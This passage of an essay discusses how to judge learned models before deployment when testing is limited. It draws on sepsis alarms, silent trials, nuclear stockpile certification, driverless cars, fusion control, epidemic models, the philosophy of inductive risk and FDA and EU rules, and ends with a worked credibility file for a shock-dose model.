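Hospitals have also adopted learned systems before independent researchers tested them. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm built into widely used hospital software, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

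The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alarm threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alarms in 6,971 hospital stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alarms were false.

These figures describe an old version of the model. Epic released a revised one in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Researchers have also become stricter about when a prediction must be made to count. In a 2024 study of the original model, Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, and found that it performed about as well as chance. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from data that doctors generated after they became worried, such as test orders.

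There is now evidence about survival for other alarms. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 sepsis patients flagged by a learned system called TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours. The comparison was not randomised, and a ward that answers alarms quickly may also give better care in other ways.

Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced a sepsis alarm on 45 Saudi hospital wards in random order, a design called a stepped wedge, and compared wards before and after the change. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alarm, after adjustment. The alarm used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, not a learned model. A hospital choosing between this rule and a more sophisticated model that has not been tested in a trial would have better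 evidence for the rule.

### Silent trials and staged release

A silent trial could have exposed the sepsis alarm's weakness before the alarm interrupted anyone. In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient data but hides its output from staff, and researchers later compare its predictions with what happened.

*The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its first silent trial, when no infant's care depended on it. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After the team corrected these problems, the AUC in two further silent trials was between 0.85 and 0.91.

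Researchers can also learn only a limited amount about treatment from a silent trial. If doctors still give the high dose to 0.4% of shock patients, a silent trial with 1,000 patients will include about four who receive it. Researchers can check the program's forecasts for the standard dose and count how often it disagrees with doctors, but they can't find out whether its advice saves lives unless doctors follow it.

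Zhao therefore places limited decision support after the silent stage, and then a controlled study as the risk permits. For the high dose, a hospital might first show the recommendation to a few senior doctors who can reject it. If there is doubt about which dose is better, the hospital could then randomise consenting patients, with an independent committee that can stop the trial. Each stage exposes more people only after the previous one has gone well.

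Researchers can learn faster when decisions carry little risk. In a micro-randomised trial, an app might choose at random several times a day whether to remind someone to walk, producing hundreds of comparisons from one person. A useless reminder does little harm. But Zhao warns that such trials often measure the immediate response, such as a short walk, rather than lasting health.

Testing continues after release because the system changes the care recorded in later data. Zhao recommends tracking the system's actions and patients' outcomes, and reviewing the system or returning to the earlier one if these shift materially.

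### What a small trial can rule out

The calculation behind the 150 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below 2% also limits what a small trial can show about harm. If each patient independently has a probability h of harm, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest harm rate that the trial leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

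If a trial of 300 patients finds no harm, the result is still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a system used on 100,000 patients would injure 1,000 of them. None of RL-DITR's 16 patients had severe low blood sugar, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

The formula also assumes that researchers can recognise the harm when it happens. Of 300 patients in shock, about 60 would die on the standard dose, and that number typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance. A program that killed an extra 1% of patients would add three deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

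Detecting such harm requires a comparison group and many more patients. If the high dose saved 90% of patients, compared with 80% in the comparison group, a randomised trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the high dose saved only 78%, close to the estimate corrected for severity, the trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group to have the same chance.

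## Fields other than medicine that cannot test freely

With enough time and money, a group of hospitals could recruit those 13,000 patients. The engineers who assess American nuclear weapons have not run a full test since 1992, yet every year they must tell the government whether the weapons would work. Developers of driverless cars, fusion researchers and public health agencies can test more than the weapons engineers can, but not freely.

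### Certifying a weapon nobody may set off

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A 2009 review by the National Academies describes what replaced them: computer simulations of the explosion, records of old tests, smaller experiments with no nuclear explosion, and the judgement of weapons designers.

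President Trump ordered new nuclear weapons tests in 2025, but his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions (ExchangeMonitor, *Trump*, 2025). In March 2026, the nominee to head US nuclear forces saw no need for warhead tests, although another official did not rule them out (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026).

Since 2001 the weapons laboratories have organised their evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU):

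1. Experts list the points at which the weapon must succeed, called performance gates.
2. For each gate, they estimate the threshold for success and the lowest value they expect in normal operation. The difference is the margin, M.
3. They estimate how far each of those two figures could be wrong, and combine the errors into a total uncertainty, U.
4. They divide M by U. A ratio far above 1 gives confidence, while a ratio near 1 calls for a closer look.

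The National Academies illustrate this with a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15 volts, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3. Even if both errors go the wrong way, the detonator gets 140 volts and needs 105.

Engineers can test many detonators. For gates inside the explosion, the estimates depend on simulations, and an error may go unnoticed. Suppose a gate has a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 20, for a ratio of 1.5. Someone then discovers an overlooked source of error worth 15. If the two errors are independent, they will often partly cancel, and the usual formula gives

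U = √(20² + 15²) = 25

which lowers the ratio to 1.2. If both errors could push the same way, perhaps because they come from the same faulty simulation, the cautious choice is to add them. The uncertainty is then 35 and the ratio 0.86, so the gate could fail in the worst case.

Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, describe both rules and call addition the more conservative. Choosing between them requires knowing how the errors are related, which is hard to establish for an error nobody has noticed. The US government's audit office, GAO, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives were combining uncertainties in different ways. Officials at one laboratory said the scientific support for their method was limited.

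The ratio is also ambiguous unless everyone defines its terms the same way. The National Academies found no agreement on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.5 leaves a 6.7% chance of failure under the first definition and 0.13% under the second. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting the uncertainty, so the same detonator would score 2.3 instead of 3.3. They also warn that the ratio must be much higher if the distribution has long tails, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common.

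### What the National Academies criticised

The review called QMU "sound and valuable" but held that it could not certify a warhead by itself. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the review, sets out the main weaknesses:

- The simulations represented some physical processes crudely and left others out, possibly including some that nobody had recognised as important.
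- Four adjustable numbers, known as knobs, stood in for physics that scientists did not understand in detail. Modellers set them to match old tests, so a good match to those tests is weaker evidence than it looks.
- The laboratories did not estimate the numerical errors that arise when a computer divides space and time into finite steps. They could therefore blame a discrepancy on the physics when the arithmetic was at fault.
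- The list of performance gates was incomplete.
- The method relied on expert judgement, and the number of people with the necessary experience was likely to fall.

To estimate uncertainty, the laboratories mostly varied a simulation's inputs and observed how much the output changed. The National Academies noted that this method relies on the unstated assumption that an imperfect simulation still gets these sensitivities right. Ensembles of world models have the same weakness, since disagreement among the models cannot reveal an error they all share.

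The chapter concludes that only comparison with experiments connects a simulation to reality, and that even a good record of these comparisons does not show how accurate the next prediction will be. Someone has to judge whether the new case is similar enough to the old ones.

That judgement became urgent when the government proposed a replacement warhead that it would never test. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that laboratories could in principle certify a new design if it was "close" enough to tested ones and its ratios of margin to uncertainty were about 3 or more. A design between two successful ones would be much safer to certify than one beyond them. But the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness. The direction of a change matters as well as its size, and widening one margin can narrow another.

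This is the problem of support in a different field. A dose halfway between the standard and high doses falls between two that doctors have used, but double the high dose is larger than both.

The National Academies also give an example of why a single probability can mislead. Suppose a weapon has a 90% chance of working. This might mean that manufacturing varies, so nine devices in ten work. Using two devices then raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. Or it might mean that the devices are practically identical and scientists are 90% sure of the physics. Then either all of them work or none do, and using a second device does not raise the chance of success. Similarly, a "90% chance of success" for a treatment could mean that one patient in ten will not respond, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that it works for nobody.

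The laboratories do not multiply their ratios into one probability that a weapon will work. An advisory panel cited by GAO had seen no evidence that a method for doing so existed, even in principle. Goodwin and Juzaitis, two senior managers at the laboratories, expect a major surprise in the stockpile every few years (*National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, 2006). They recommend that red teams look for failures missing from the list. These are separate groups with the authority to question the designers' work and run their own analyses.

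According to a National Research Council report quoted by the Hoover Institution, very small nuclear tests would be of limited value to the United States compared with the tools it already has. But nobody has checked the whole method against an actual nuclear explosion since 1992, so its record consists of problems found and fixed rather than explosions correctly predicted.

### Cars and the arithmetic of rare deaths

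Developers may test driverless cars on public roads, but deaths are so rare that ordinary driving reveals little about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving it would take. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning that limits what a small trial can show about harm, a fleet would need

3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

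without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so the equivalent of the first test takes only about 4 million miles.

Large fleets have weakened the practical side of this argument. In February 2026, Waymo said that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, with an interval from 39% to 99%. This is strong evidence of a benefit, though the interval is wide because such crashes are rare.

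The logical part of the argument still holds. A company cannot drive 275 million miles before it exposes the public to its cars. It also keeps changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

Simulators help by producing dangerous situations on demand. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, is a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. It produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather, and generate events that the fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

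Developers can check simulated traffic against recordings of real traffic. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), Montali and colleagues gave each competing simulator about one second of recorded traffic and asked for 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depended on how well the simulated speeds, distances and collisions matched what had happened. This check works for ordinary traffic, but developers have too few recordings of rare events, such as an elephant on the road, to run it on those. They therefore test the simulator least reliably on the events for which they need it most.

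Driving on public roads still exposes failures that simulation missed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases. Stopped school buses are not unusual or hard to simulate, but someone has to think to test whether the car responds correctly to them.

A model may also be the only way to judge a real crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The car's speeds come from recorded data, but the human driver's speed is a counterfactual that no further driving can confirm for this crash.

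### Fusion machines that survive a failed run

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas of charged particles hot enough for nuclear fusion. A control error can make the plasma collapse within milliseconds. That wastes an expensive run and may damage the machine, but researchers can usually repair it and try again.

Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in a physics simulator and then ran it on a real tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. The policy adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas going at once.

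Two precautions helped the policy cope with the simulator's errors. The team varied uncertain physical quantities during training, so the policy could not rely on one exact value. They also discouraged it from entering conditions that they knew the simulator modeled poorly. This second precaution resembles the penalties and halted rollouts of cautious offline learning, except that here physicists could say in advance where their equations would be inaccurate.

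Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) studied a problem closer to the medical one in *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict a disturbance that can destroy the plasma. They then used its predictions to train a policy that adjusts the heating and the plasma's shape while keeping the predicted risk below a limit. On the real machine, the policy kept the plasma stable under conditions prone to the disturbance.

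A few successful runs do not establish a low failure rate, but they show that a policy trained on records can work in reality. The researchers learned this within seconds of switching the policy on, whereas no hospital could check a policy for treating shock so easily.

Larger machines will allow fewer mistakes. ITER, under construction in France, will hold far more energy than DIII-D, and a violent collapse of its plasma could do serious damage. Its operators will have to rely partly on evidence from smaller tokamaks, so it again matters how closely those machines resemble ITER. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would use simulation to plan the operation of SPARC, a tokamak that had not yet run.

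### Epidemics, where a policy changes its own evidence

A government cannot replay an epidemic with the schools open. It also cannot treat its data as a fixed window on the disease, because its decisions affect how people behave and what gets counted. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, build both effects into a framework with three parts:

- Policy: aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ)
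- Epidemic: xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)
- Data: oₜ ~ Ω(oₜ | xₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ summarises past data and decisions, and aₜ is the next measure, such as a mask rule. The hidden state xₜ includes true infections, immunity, contacts between people and their willingness to comply. The observations oₜ include reported cases and hospital admissions. The earlier action aₜ₋₁ appears in the third line because a policy can change the data even when the epidemic stays the same.

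Suppose 10,000 people catch a disease in a week and testing finds 20% of them, so the authorities report 2,000 cases. They then restrict gatherings and expand testing. Infections fall to 8,000, but testing now finds 40% of them, so reported cases rise to 3,200. Someone using a model that treats reported cases as infections would conclude that the measures had increased infections by 60%, when infections had fallen by 20%.

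People's answers can also mislead. Memon and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation showed that about 90% did not. In their own simulation, an authority that believed such answers overestimated compliance and responded too weakly, so it took longer to bring the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) below 1.

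Hospital admissions also reflect infections from days or weeks earlier, so a good policy may seem to fail at first. As in intensive care, a model can forecast well without having learned what any policy does.

Memon and colleagues tested their approach on COVID-19 data from all 50 US states. A language model trained on these data predicted the weekly trend in hospital admissions, and other language models proposed measures for six weeks from September 2022. Actual admissions fell by 37.1% over that period. In the simulation, they fell by 46.5% with measures proposed by GPT-4o-mini, and by 48.7% with measures proposed by Qwen-7B after the researchers used simulated results to refine its instructions.

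These gains compare the proposals' simulated results in the learned model with the states' observed results. If the model overstated every policy's benefit by ten percentage points, that error alone would produce an apparent gain of this size. A fairer test would run the states' actual measures through the same model. Refining the proposals on simulated results may also favor changes that score well only because of the model's errors.

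Some epidemic policies can be tested experimentally. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in a random half of about 600 villages in Bangladesh. Observers counted mask wearers instead of asking people whether they wore masks, and found that proper use rose from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. Such a trial can supply one of the numbers that modellers would otherwise have to guess, though it cannot show what closing a whole country's schools would do.

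### What medicine can borrow

The ratio of margin to uncertainty is easy to calculate for the shock archive. Before any correction, survival is 10 percentage points higher on the high dose than on the standard dose, which is the margin. The high dose's true survival rate could be 13 points below the recorded rate, and the standard dose's about 1 point above, so the uncertainty is about 14 points. The ratio is therefore 10/14, or about 0.7, which is too low for any weapons laboratory to accept. After correction for severity, the high dose is expected to do worse than the standard dose, so the margin is negative and reducing the uncertainty can't make the ratio acceptable.

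Medicine can less easily rely on the kind of physics that supports estimates in other fields. Weapons scientists lack complete equations for a nuclear explosion, but conservation of energy holds in every test. The mechanistic constraints that Chen and Zhu propose for medicine are looser and usually don't determine which of two doses to give. A body also reacts to treatment, much as a population reacts to a policy, so a drug that raises blood pressure today may work less well tomorrow.

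Parts that can be tested repeatedly provide more evidence. Officials at the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives told GAO that Sandia, which handles the other components, could run hundreds of tests and use ordinary statistics. Sandia's officials disagreed, saying that they could not afford enough tests and that no test reproduced the conditions of a nuclear explosion. A hospital testing an automated drip faces similar limits. It can run the pump, sensor and software thousands of times on a bench to rule out many mechanical failures, but none of those runs includes a patient with failing kidneys, and patients vary far more than pumps of the same model.

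Small-scale tests transfer best where harm appears quickly and doctors can reverse it, which is why the diabetes simulator could lead to supervised human trials. For a new drug, researchers often give a low dose to a few volunteers, wait, and raise it in steps, so that each new dose is close to one people have already tolerated. The steps protect volunteers only if the effects of one dose appear before the next dose, and if no sharp threshold lies between the two doses. A trial that approached double the high dose in this way could detect a dangerous rise in blood pressure within minutes but easily miss kidney damage that takes a month to appear.

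## Who must know what before deployment

Even after a careful trial, somebody has to judge whether the results justify giving everyone else the dose. Statistics can describe the evidence, but how much evidence is enough also depends on the harm a mistake would do.

### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that moral judgement is part of scientific work itself.

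Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could not practise that decision, and he was not sure they had consciously asked what probability they needed.

A simple formula shows how the threshold moves. Let p be the probability that a new dose is better than the old one. If it is better, it saves G extra patients in every hundred, and if it is worse, it loses L. Adopting it gives the higher expected survival when

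p > L ÷ (L + G)

With G = 10, the hospital needs a probability of only 17% if L = 2, but 75% if L = 30. The formula gives equal weight to a death the new dose causes and a death it fails to prevent. A hospital that gives double weight to the deaths it causes needs 86% when L = 30, and no amount of data can show whether it should use that weighting.

People make this choice even when they follow a convention. Rudner quotes a textbook saying there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels. In the shock archive, moving from a 95% interval to a 90% one changed the recommended dose.

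### Reporting a probability and leaving the choice to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should state the probability of a hypothesis and let each user decide, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That may be enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. A single verdict would be wrong for one of them, and always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for users who need less certainty. In the drug example, the developer would report the probability that the high dose is better, and the hospital would set the threshold.

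Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which itself requires a judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides. Someone has to classify a borderline slide before anyone can report a probability. Calling it harmless risks missing a danger, while calling it a tumour risks needless regulation. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* likewise holds that scientists weigh possible errors even when they formulate the evidence.

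The shock archive has the same problem. If every survival rate is equally likely beforehand, the raw records give about a 93% chance that the high dose is better than the standard one. Correcting for severity lowers the chance to about 31%. The right figure depends on when nurses graded severity and how doctors chose the doses. A developer who cannot find this out still has to report something, and only the 93% would pass a 75% threshold.

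Jeffrey's defenders could say that the developer should report both figures and the assumption behind each, which works well when only one assumption is in doubt. But a learned model depends on dozens of choices, such as the time step, the reward and the treatment of missing readings, and nobody can report a probability for every combination. The hospital needs to know which choices changed the answer to set its own threshold sensibly.

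Some philosophers accept that actions require value judgements but deny that beliefs do. Deployment is an action, so that dispute does not affect the argument here.

### Trusting a method nobody can follow

Even with full disclosure, a hospital cannot trace how a large neural network arrived at its forecast. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that trust can still be justified. Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that people may trust a simulation's result if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: verification and validation, tests of whether results survive changes in the model, the method's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended the view to algorithms in general, as an alternative to explaining their inner workings.

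Medicine offers some support for this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, but they could usually see within an hour whether it worked.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that an algorithm can be highly reliable and still make rare, catastrophic errors. Suppose a dosing system gives good advice to 9,999 patients and kills the next one with a dose that any nurse would have questioned. A reliabilist can reply that the system is still reliable. If so, reliability alone cannot settle whether to use it, because a success rate counts every error equally, and Rudner's argument shows why worse errors should count for more.

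Reliabilism has a bigger difficulty when nobody can observe the reliability. For the high dose, the four kinds of evidence give little help:

- Verification can show that the code does what its authors intended, but validation needs outcomes on the high dose, and there are only 40.
- Varying the model shows whether the forecast is stable. Models trained on the same confounded records may all agree on the wrong answer.
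- The method has no history of successful dose recommendations for shock. Success in video games or with robots says little about it.
- Experts chose the standard dose 99.6% of the time, for reasons the archive does not record.

These signs could still justify trust if methods that showed them had usually turned out to be right. To establish that, researchers would need many learned policies that looked good on records and then went through a prospective trial, but few learned policies have reached such a trial.

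*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a system may not assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Without a track record to examine, they need more understanding. An engineer who knows how the kidneys clear a drug can calculate how much of it an untried dose would leave in the body, which a list of past successes would not make possible.

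A world model may not contain the knowledge needed before deployment. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction from assurance, the justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting. The model often omits operating assumptions, safety limits and causal dependencies, so somebody has to write them down separately.

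### The official method

Regulators have a procedure for deciding how much evidence a model needs. It comes from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of stress in a heart valve. In November 2023, the FDA built on the standard in guidance for device makers who submit simulation results, but that guidance excludes models that rely on machine learning alone.

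The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) adapts the main ideas to AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular use. The draft has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and any other evidence that will bear on the question.
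3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, with stricter criteria for higher risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

In the FDA's clinical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to pick low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else will inform that choice. The consequence of a wrong choice is also high, because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction without proper treatment. Model risk combines influence and consequence, so it is high too.

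In another example, a vision system checks the volume in vials of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the factory also measures a sample from every batch by other means, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The consequence rating does not depend on how the model is used, so a company cannot lower it by promising careful use. The company can lower the model's influence by adding other evidence. A doctor's approval counts as additional evidence only if the doctor has information the model lacks. A doctor who sees only the model's forecast adds little, and the mammography experiment showed that a wrong suggestion can easily mislead even experts. The FDA therefore asks companies to evaluate the human and the AI as a team when a person is involved in the decision.

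Companies should also test the model on data independent of the data used to build it, for example from another trial or health system, and report a confidence interval with every performance figure. If the model isn't credible enough, they can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, collect more data, introduce controls, change the model, or narrow or abandon its use.

The procedure makes the moral choice visible but leaves it to experts, companies and the FDA, who must judge what counts as "high" risk and what error rate is low enough. The FDA gives no number for either. The procedure also requires more evidence for riskier uses but does nothing to help produce it, and that evidence is especially scarce when the treatment or the harm is rare.

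### Where the rules stand in December 2026

V&V 40 is a voluntary standard, and the 2023 guidance is final but not binding. *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* (Henderson) reports that the 2025 document was still a draft in mid-2026, more than a year after the comment period closed. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which do not bind companies either (FDA, 2026).

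Departures at the agency have added to the uncertainty. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that it was unclear who now leads the FDA's efforts on AI. A November page by the FDA (2026) still describes a regulatory framework as a key priority. (Under a presidential order, the page calls the technology "super intelligence".)

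The draft would not normally cover a program that recommends doses at the bedside. If the FDA regulated such a program, it would do so as a medical device. The rules for devices are changing too. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in August that the FDA was considering a competency-based approach to devices that use generative AI (*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). In October, a senator published a draft bill to give the FDA new powers over AI (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). The same month, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb proposed separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). He thinks regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

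The European Union's AI Act (2024), a binding law, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The developer must also give users instructions that state the system's accuracy, limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. A hospital using the system must follow those instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

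These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028, and a month later it proposed regulating medical devices mainly through their own legislation. European device law already requires clinical evidence, so a dosing system is still regulated in the meantime.

### Dividing the duties

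A sensible principle is to give each duty to whoever can most easily find out the relevant facts:

| | What they must find out | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which patients and treatments the records cover, what the estimates assume and how the model fails | State these limits where users will see them |
| Regulator | Whether the evidence supports the claimed use | Refuse or narrow unsupported uses |
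| Hospital | Whether its patients, staff and equipment resemble those in the tests | Run a silent trial, train staff, monitor results and stop the system if necessary |
| Clinician | Whether this patient falls within the stated limits | Follow, override or question the advice, and report failures |

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* places more responsibility on the deployer, who must establish before deployment that the learned environment used to train or test a system is valid for the intended use. An error in the environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it, so checking after a failure is too late.

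A hospital can do part of this checking alone. Researchers in Michigan could test the Epic sepsis alarm without the developer's help because hospital records show which patients developed sepsis. But because those records do not show what would have happened on a different dose, a hospital checking treatment advice depends on the developer for facts such as how many patients received each treatment and how doctors chose the treatments.

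Without a clear division of responsibility, the developer may expect the doctor to catch mistakes, while the doctor assumes the hospital checked the system, the hospital relies on the regulator, and the regulator relies on the developer's file. Stanford Law School recommends a time-stamped record that links what the system perceived to the state it inferred and the action it took, along with model versions and human interventions. It also asks who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment, and a hospital should be able to name these people.

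### Limits that nobody disclosed

If the screen shows only "high dose: 90% chance of survival", the doctor cannot tell that the figure comes from 40 patients, ten of them severe cases. People are usually to blame for acting in ignorance only if they could reasonably have avoided that ignorance, and a doctor with a few minutes to treat shock cannot check the records behind the figure. Likewise, if Clifford's shipowner had hidden the ship's repair history from the captain, the captain would not have shared the owner's guilt for sending out an unsound ship.

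American courts reason similarly about drugs. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor, but it loses this defence if it kept a risk from the doctor. Courts have not settled how far the doctrine extends to software. Since 2016 US law has also exempted some advisory software from device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, which they could not do if the software gave them only a figure such as 90%.

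In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. An injured patient may have a claim against the developer without showing that the doctor was careless.

Doctors and hospitals still have some responsibility when a developer leaves out information. A doctor can notice when a forecast lacks a number of cases or a range, and can ask why before a patient arrives. The hospital can do more, because it can refuse to buy a system whose developer will not answer. Doctors also remain responsible for what they can observe, such as a patient whose blood pressure is already too high.

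Sometimes the developer does not know about a limit either, such as a dangerous allergy that no record mentions. It should then be held responsible for how thoroughly it looked, including whether it asked intensive care doctors what the records leave out. An instruction to "use clinical judgement" cannot transfer that duty to someone who never saw the records.

### The cost of waiting

Careful assessment takes time, and patients die in the meantime. If the high dose really saves 90% of patients, a hospital that treats 1,000 shock patients a year loses 100 more people each year it keeps to the standard dose. Critics can add that doctors never properly tested much of usual care, so it seems unfair to demand trials only of its replacements.

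Usual medical care can be ineffective or harmful. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) identified 363 articles in a leading medical journal that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler alternative, or worse. In an earlier case, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

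But that case also supports caution. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, and doctors had reasonably expected this to save lives. A model that predicted heart rhythm perfectly would have recommended them.

A hospital that keeps using the standard dose can expect roughly the survival rate in its records, even if nobody knows whether that dose is the best one. It has no comparable forecast for giving everyone the high dose.

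The difference matters less when usual care is very poor. If 95% of patients die on the existing treatment, a new one can cause at most five more deaths per hundred patients. If it might save 20 per hundred, the threshold falls to 5/25, or 20%. Jeffrey criticised the rule of always choosing the option with the least bad worst case, because it treats nature as an opponent. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right but noted that nobody had explained when. Extreme caution is plausibly right when the possible harm is irreversible and the existing treatment works tolerably well.

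Instead of delaying or deploying immediately, a hospital could also randomise its next 400 consenting patients between the doses. If the high dose saves 90%, the trial will probably show it, but about 20 people will die who would have lived had everyone received that dose. If it saves only 70%, the trial will lead to about 20 extra deaths, while giving the high dose to all 1,000 patients over a year would lead to 100. The lives at stake are therefore a much stronger reason to start a trial quickly than to skip it.

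### The file for the high dose

Suppose a developer wants its model to recommend the high dose for shock. The FDA's steps were not written for bedside software, but they show what the file should contain:

| Step | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Question | Do more adults in shock survive if treatment starts with the high dose instead of the standard dose? |
| Context of use | The model recommends a starting dose and a doctor approves it. No trial or other study supports the choice. |
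| Model risk | Influence is high because nothing else favours the high dose. The consequence is high because a wrong dose can kill. |
| Plan | Before testing, set a pass mark, such as a 95% interval for survival that lies entirely above 80%. Use independent patients and correct for severity. |
| Results | 36 of 40 survived, with an interval of 77% to 96%. After correction for severity, the estimate is 78.1%. |
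| Adequacy | The model fails for this use. |

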